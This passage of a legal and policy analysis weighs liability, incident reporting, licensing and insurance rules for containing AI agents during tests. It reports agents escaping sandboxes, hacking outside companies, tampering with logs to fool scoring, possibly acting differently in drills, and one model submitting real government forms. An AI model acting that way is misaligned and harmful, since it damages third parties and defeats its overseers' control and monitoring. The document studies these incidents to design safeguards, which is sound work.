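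The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix by order. But one team can examine several developers, as METR showed when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A team that sees several companies can recognize when one of them answers alerts much more slowly than the rest. Fair comparisons would require tests that other assessors can repeat. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's new arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

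The FTC could split the work between a security firm and a few specialists in AI agents. The firm would test the connections and run the drills, which requires ordinary technical skill, and the specialists would design the escape attempts and review the results. The FTC would still need its own staff who could read the reports and act on them. It received PwC's assessments of Facebook, but the press revealed how much data Cambridge Analytica had taken.

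## Where the duty falls short and what stricter rules would add

An order and a competent assessor can stop a developer from repeating a mistake, but usually only after the mistake has harmed someone else. This is one of five weaknesses in a duty of reasonable containment. Some stricter rules would fix them, but those rules have drawbacks.

### Learning from accidents

Judge Hand ruled on radios after two tugs had lost their barges, and the FTC wrote about circuit breakers after Nomad's users had lost $100 million. Setting standards after accidents works as long as people can recover from each one. A better standard for the next test would not help patients who died because an escaped agent shut down their hospitals.

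The threat of a lawsuit also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the developer can pay, a problem that Kierans and colleagues compare to nuclear accidents. Suppose a developer with $3 billion in assets plans a test with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected 0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million of damage, so the Hand formula requires it. But the developer can lose at most $3 billion, so the safeguard saves it only 0.0005 × $3 billion = $1.5 million, and a developer that cared only about its own money would skip it.

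A regulator does not have to wait for the accident, however. The FTC acted against Microsoft without a known breach, and an inspector can check a sandbox before anything escapes from it. Regulators can also learn from smaller failures. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for the most advanced AI. The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

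By that definition, a control incident had already occurred in June, when the agents took over OpenAI's package server two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. A regulator that heard about it could have asked OpenAI to stop. But small failures provide little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never come close to happening, so the duty remains weakest against the most serious risks.

### Cases take years and models take months

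The FTC brought the 47 security cases in the Atlantic Council's study over about two decades, and each took a long time. The agency announced its complaint against Illuminate four years after the breach and its complaint against Nomad more than three years after the hack. At that pace, a complaint about OpenAI's July test would come in 2029 or 2030, when nobody will be testing the same models.

The duty would apply from the day a developer runs a test, and developers can respond to an investigation long before it ends. The FTC demanded documents about three months after the attack, and California sued a month later. The delay matters more for the details of the duty, because a developer may know that it must stop a dangerous run quickly but wait years to learn whether an hour is quick enough.

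### Custom set by the companies under judgment

When deciding what security is reasonable, courts often start with what careful companies do, but only a few companies run the most capable agents, and they are the likely defendants. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful developers have to be. Competition may also keep the industry's usual precautions weak. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) that developers have a strong incentive to skip security controls unless their competitors have them too.

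Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find a whole industry careless, but only if there is a better practice to compare the industry's with, and the federal guidance now supplies one. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible, using each computing environment only once, limiting communication between agents, and testing the controls by attacking them before relying on them. They also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." A developer whose agent escapes after October 2026 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

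The guidance is voluntary, and phrases such as "where possible" let a developer decide that a safeguard was not possible. A court would still have to determine whether it was, but it could start from a standard that the defendants did not write.

### A system that may work against its own containment

Data-security law deals mostly with attackers who start outside a company's network. They also adapt to defenses, so no company can assume that last year's security will be enough. But an agent under test starts inside the network, with tools and perhaps some working credentials, and it may behave well only when it believes it is in a drill.

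A clean record therefore puts only an upper limit on the likely escape rate. Suppose a developer has run an agent 1,000 times without an escape. If the true chance of an escape were 0.3 percent per run, the developer would still see no escapes about 5 percent of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the developer can rule out rates above 0.3 percent with reasonable confidence, but not rates much below it. At 0.3 percent, a later test with 20,000 agents would produce about 60 escapes. This calculation assumes that the later runs resemble the earlier ones, which they won't if the developer has changed the model or if the agent recognized the earlier runs as tests.

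The best response is the draft duty's requirement that containment work even if the agent ignores its instructions. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) recommends isolation designed for a hostile agent, monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own logs, and an off switch that works without its cooperation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that developers might have to fly engineers to a data center to plug directly into the network instead of working through the cloud. An agent cannot use persuasion to cross a physical gap in the network. This isolation slows research, and some risk remains because people still have to read the agent's output and may run its code.

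### Escapes that nobody reports

A regulator cannot judge a test it does not know about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two incidents that AI companies were slow to disclose. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

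Regulators can also learn about incidents from sources such as whistleblowers, subpoenas and victims. But a subpoena is most useful to an agency that already suspects something, and two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins. The duty needs a reporting law to support it, and the main American reporting law did not clearly apply to the July incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. At a hearing on August 10, an official from that office said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco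 news site. The law recognizes four categories of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
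3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the first three categories require actual harm. The July attack injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the third category covers loss of control only if someone gets hurt.

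The fourth category is harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks, and that the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it. The outside review in August found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, which strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI could reply that those agents were trying to fool the scoring system, not the company's monitoring.

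The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception. The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the incident too far removed from mass injury or enormous property damage. California could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, as well as models that evade their developer's control. The state would still have to show that the July incident made a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

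The official's reading is therefore defensible, though others are possible. The larger problem is that a developer must resolve these questions before it knows whether it has to report, but the state needs the report to answer them. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in 2027, but Fischer and Presta note that both states use essentially the same definition, which no breakout has clearly met.

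SB 53 has other provisions that bear on containment. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California SB 53* (2025) also contains a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A plaintiff could cite that finding in a negligence case, although it does not create a duty by itself.

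*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to widen the law. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, but not the message board in May, because those agents were still inside OpenAI's network when they set it up.

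European law is broader but also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the July incident arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office anyway, but the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

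### What the federal mandate changes

The White House began demanding reports on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had misused a government website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It sent 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

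The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the requirement applies to all AI companies and that the task force called it "not optional." Until then, the administration had relied, at least formally, on voluntary measures.

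The mandate is broader than SB 53 because it does not require an injury or a catastrophic risk, but its legal force is doubtful. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, but cites no statute, does not define "incident" and names no penalty. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A developer that did not report an incident might not be breaking the law, but it would risk the administration's anger and perhaps the attention of the FTC, whose chairman co-chairs the task force.

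The mandate could still affect a lawsuit. A developer can no longer say that nobody expected it to report an escape promptly. The definitions of control incidents and near-misses, which the three agencies published a week later, also make the word "incident" less vague. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, although nobody hacked anything. The task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Congress could provide the missing legal authority. According to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his bill would make leading developers tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous abilities in their models.

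A reporting law also has to deal with incidents that developers are slow to discover. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the last few days of that delay. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends covering near-misses and incidents during training, specifying the data that developers must preserve, and making it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Easier tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which called the police without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

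Candid reports are also useful to plaintiffs, because they may record what engineers knew and when. GovAI therefore proposes testing safe harbors, which protect companies that report early. The administration may be moving the same way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, says that in November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Aviation offers a cautious model. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes get no protection. A safe harbor for developers could likewise reduce government penalties for a reported near-miss without taking away a victim's right to sue.

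### Strict liability

Four alternatives would go further than a duty of reasonable care. Each repairs some of the weaknesses and brings costs of its own.

| Alternative | What it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for dangerous tests | Courts can decide who pays without relying on custom or estimating the risk | Developers may drop useful tests or stop looking for escapes |
| Fixed technical rules | Developers know the minimum before the first case | Rules go out of date |
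| Licensing with containment levels | The government checks the sandbox before harm occurs | Delay, and an advantage for established companies |
| Compulsory insurance | Victims get paid even if the developer runs out of money | Insurers have little data for setting prices |

American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. In 1948 the California Supreme Court applied it to an exterminator whose cyanide gas had escaped from a basement and poisoned a pharmacy worker in the same building. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because it creates a risk to computer systems that nobody can fully remove. He adds that under strict liability, courts would no longer have to work through the latest research to decide what care was reasonable,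 and developers could not pass their costs on to outsiders.

Many state courts, including California's, weigh six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, and no single factor is decisive.

| Factor | Applied to agent testing |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Strong for a hacking agent with a route to the internet, though most harm so far has been to data |
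| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Weak on the record so far, stronger if agents could reach hospitals or power grids |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed |
| The activity is uncommon | Favors strict liability, since few organizations test the most capable agents |
| The activity does not suit its location | Of little use, since an agent can reach distant computers from anywhere |
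| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Favors developers, since tests help them decide what protections a model needs |

The third factor is likely to matter most. In 1990 a federal appeals court heard a case about a rail tank car that had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage that care. By that reasoning, Anthropic's break-ins would not qualify for strict liability, since a basic connection check would have prevented them. OpenAI's test is a better candidate, because its agents kept finding unknown flaws. Even then, a court might conclude that a reasonable developer could have cut the connection altogether.

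Porcaro also acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for physical harm. Hugging Face would have to argue that taking over its machines was similar enough to damaging property to qualify. A state legislature could remove the doubt by passing a statute, which he suggests as an easy model.

The main argument against strict liability is that it could stop tests that are worth their risk. Suppose a test still carries $300,000 of expected harm to outsiders after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The test is worth $200,000 to the developer and another $500,000 to the public, because it leads to a safer product. Under negligence law, the careful developer pays nothing for an accident and runs the test. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $300,000 but gain only $200,000, so it cancels a test whose total value is $700,000.

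The same example shows why supporters want strict liability. If the test had no value to the public, its harm would exceed its benefit. Negligence law would still let the developer run it, while strict liability would correctly stop it. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how much of a test's value goes to people other than the developer. That share is probably larger for a hacking evaluation before a release than for work on an internal prototype. Where strict liability discourages safety tests, the government could offset the effect by paying for some of the most useful ones.

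The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a related objection in 2024 to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. She warned that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would make them pull back and act defensively. Her objection applies less to testing, where the developer chooses the task and controls the environment. A more serious problem, which a flat ban on escapes would also create, is that developers would have less reason to search their own records for break-ins.

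Strict liability also does nothing about a developer that cannot pay. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages in small accidents for the disaster that could have happened. If experts expected one $50 billion disaster for every 1,000 minor escapes, each minor escape would cost the developer an extra $50 million. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But nobody knows the right ratio of minor escapes to disasters. The Supreme Court has also said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so a court would probably reduce such an award after an accident as small as most of those in 2026.

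### Fixed technical rules

Fixed rules would specify the precautions that strict liability leaves to developers. A regulator could require an approved list of network addresses for every hacking test, a separate copy of the logs, and a successful isolation trial before each run. Developers would know the minimum in advance, and the regulator could act on a violation without proving that harm was likely. Cappos's competition problem would also shrink, because a company that paid for these safeguards would know its rivals had to pay for them too.

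NIST, NSA and CISA have already published much of the guidance that stricter rules could use, but most of it would need more precise wording. An inspector can check whether a list of approved addresses exists, but would find it harder to check whether a company has followed "good engineering practices," which the agencies also recommend.

Fixed rules go out of date unless someone updates them. The advice to change passwords regularly lasted for years after research undermined it, and agents change faster than password habits. A company may also do only what the rules require, even when it knows that a test needs more. Rules work best for precautions that are cheap and unlikely to become harmful, such as keeping logs out of an agent's reach. They work worst for choosing a particular kind of sandbox.

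### Licensing and containment levels

Gold contrasts agent tests with experiments on dangerous viruses, which biologists conduct under strict rules. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for procedures that could spread infectious droplets. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, and requires controlled airflow and two sets of doors. At level 4, staff handle the most dangerous viruses in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The levels come from official guidance, but a laboratory must also register with the federal government and accept inspections to possess certain listed pathogens and toxins.

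A similar system for agents could let anyone test a weak agent, require an approved address list for a stronger one, and reserve the most capable hacking agents for licensed facilities with no physical connection to outside networks. Licensing would address the first weakness because a regulator would examine the containment before an irreversible accident could happen. It would also give the regulator a list of the organizations running dangerous tests, including outside firms such as Irregular.

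The comparison with biology fails in two ways. Biologists usually know which virus they are handling, while a developer may not know what a new model can do until testing it. An AI agent may also search for gaps in its containment, which a virus does not do. Licensors would have to assign a new model to a high containment level first and lower it later, which would delay research even on models that turned out to be harmless.

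A license also doesn't guarantee good maintenance. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease spread to farms near Pirbright, a licensed high-containment site in England. Investigators thought the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains, which the organizations on the site had failed to repair while they disagreed over who should pay. Like the drains, OpenAI's package server was a shared service. A licensor would have to keep inspecting the routine parts of a test facility long after approving it.

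The United States would need a new law and a well-staffed agency to license agent tests. Large developers could handle the delay and paperwork more easily than small ones, which is the "moat" Ferguson distrusts. A narrow license for only the most dangerous tests would reduce that problem, because small laboratories could do most of their work without one and rent space in a licensed facility for the rest.

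### Compulsory insurance

Nuclear power shows how insurance can help when one company cannot pay for a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor's operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that this system helps victims get paid quickly, but that the Act caps the industry's liability without limiting the damage an accident could do.

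A pool for AI developers could work the same way. If six developers each promised to pay up to $2 billion after a major accident and the responsible company failed, victims could still collect as much as $10 billion from the other five. Each developer would also have a reason to care how secure its rivals' sandboxes are. An insurer could inspect the sandboxes and charge more for weak isolation. Kierans and colleagues similarly report that insurers increasingly look at how well nuclear operators govern themselves, not only whether they follow the rules.

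But insurers set prices from past losses, and the record of escaped agents covers less than a year. A premium based on the small losses of 2026 would be too low if a disaster is possible, and one that accounted for a disaster would mostly be a guess. Insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a victim cannot recover economic losses in negligence, a larger policy will not help, so compulsory insurance makes the most sense alongside strict liability or a statute that defines the losses a developer must cover.

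### Fixed minimums under a general duty

A drafter can combine fixed rules with a duty of reasonable care, as the FTC does in its Safeguards Rule. The rule covers financial businesses such as mortgage lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans, but not banks, which have their own regulators. The FTC issued it in 2002 under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which directed federal agencies to set standards for protecting customers' financial information.

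The rule starts with a general duty to maintain a written security program suited to the company's size, complexity and activities and the sensitivity of its data. In 2021 the FTC added detailed minimum requirements. A company must put a qualified person in charge, encrypt customer information, use multifactor authentication, and record what users do on its systems. Unless it monitors those systems continuously, it must try to break into them every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. Since 2024, companies have also had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained the unencrypted information of at least 500 customers.

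Some of the minimums allow approved exceptions. For example, a company can replace multifactor authentication if the qualified person approves an equally secure alternative in writing. This makes it less likely that a fixed rule will force companies to keep using an outdated tool. Companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements, including the written risk assessment.

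For agent testing, the minimums could be the precautions that almost any developer can afford:

- an approved list of network addresses, with a written exception for tests that need the open internet
- an isolation trial before each test of a capable agent
- logs that the agent cannot alter
- a working way to stop every run, with regular drills
- prompt reports of control incidents and near-misses.

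The general duty would cover everything above that floor, such as how many independent barriers a particular agent needs. A developer that skipped the isolation trial would violate the rule even if nothing escaped, so the regulator would not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. A developer that passed the trial could still be careless if it ignored a warning like the one OpenAI received in June. Negligence law works similarly. Breaking a safety statute often establishes carelessness, but a defendant who obeyed the statute can still be found careless.

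Under this structure, the fixed rules would have covered Anthropic's mistake, and OpenAI's harder case would have fallen under the general duty. Developers would also have some definite obligations from the start, which would help when courts are slow to decide cases and there is little industry custom to follow. A developer could still cause a loss too large for it to pay, so the most dangerous tests might still need a license and insurance.

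Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the 2021 changes to the Safeguards Rule, partly because they thought the more detailed requirements were too rigid and would burden smaller companies. Someone drafting rules for AI agents could answer part of that objection by exempting weak agents instead of small firms.

Minimum requirements can also be slow to change. The FTC took 19 years to add the detailed requirements to the Safeguards Rule. A containment rule would need scheduled reviews, perhaps every year, and an agency with the power to make urgent changes between them. Congress would have to grant that power, and it should also authorize fines, because the FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of the Safeguards Rule.
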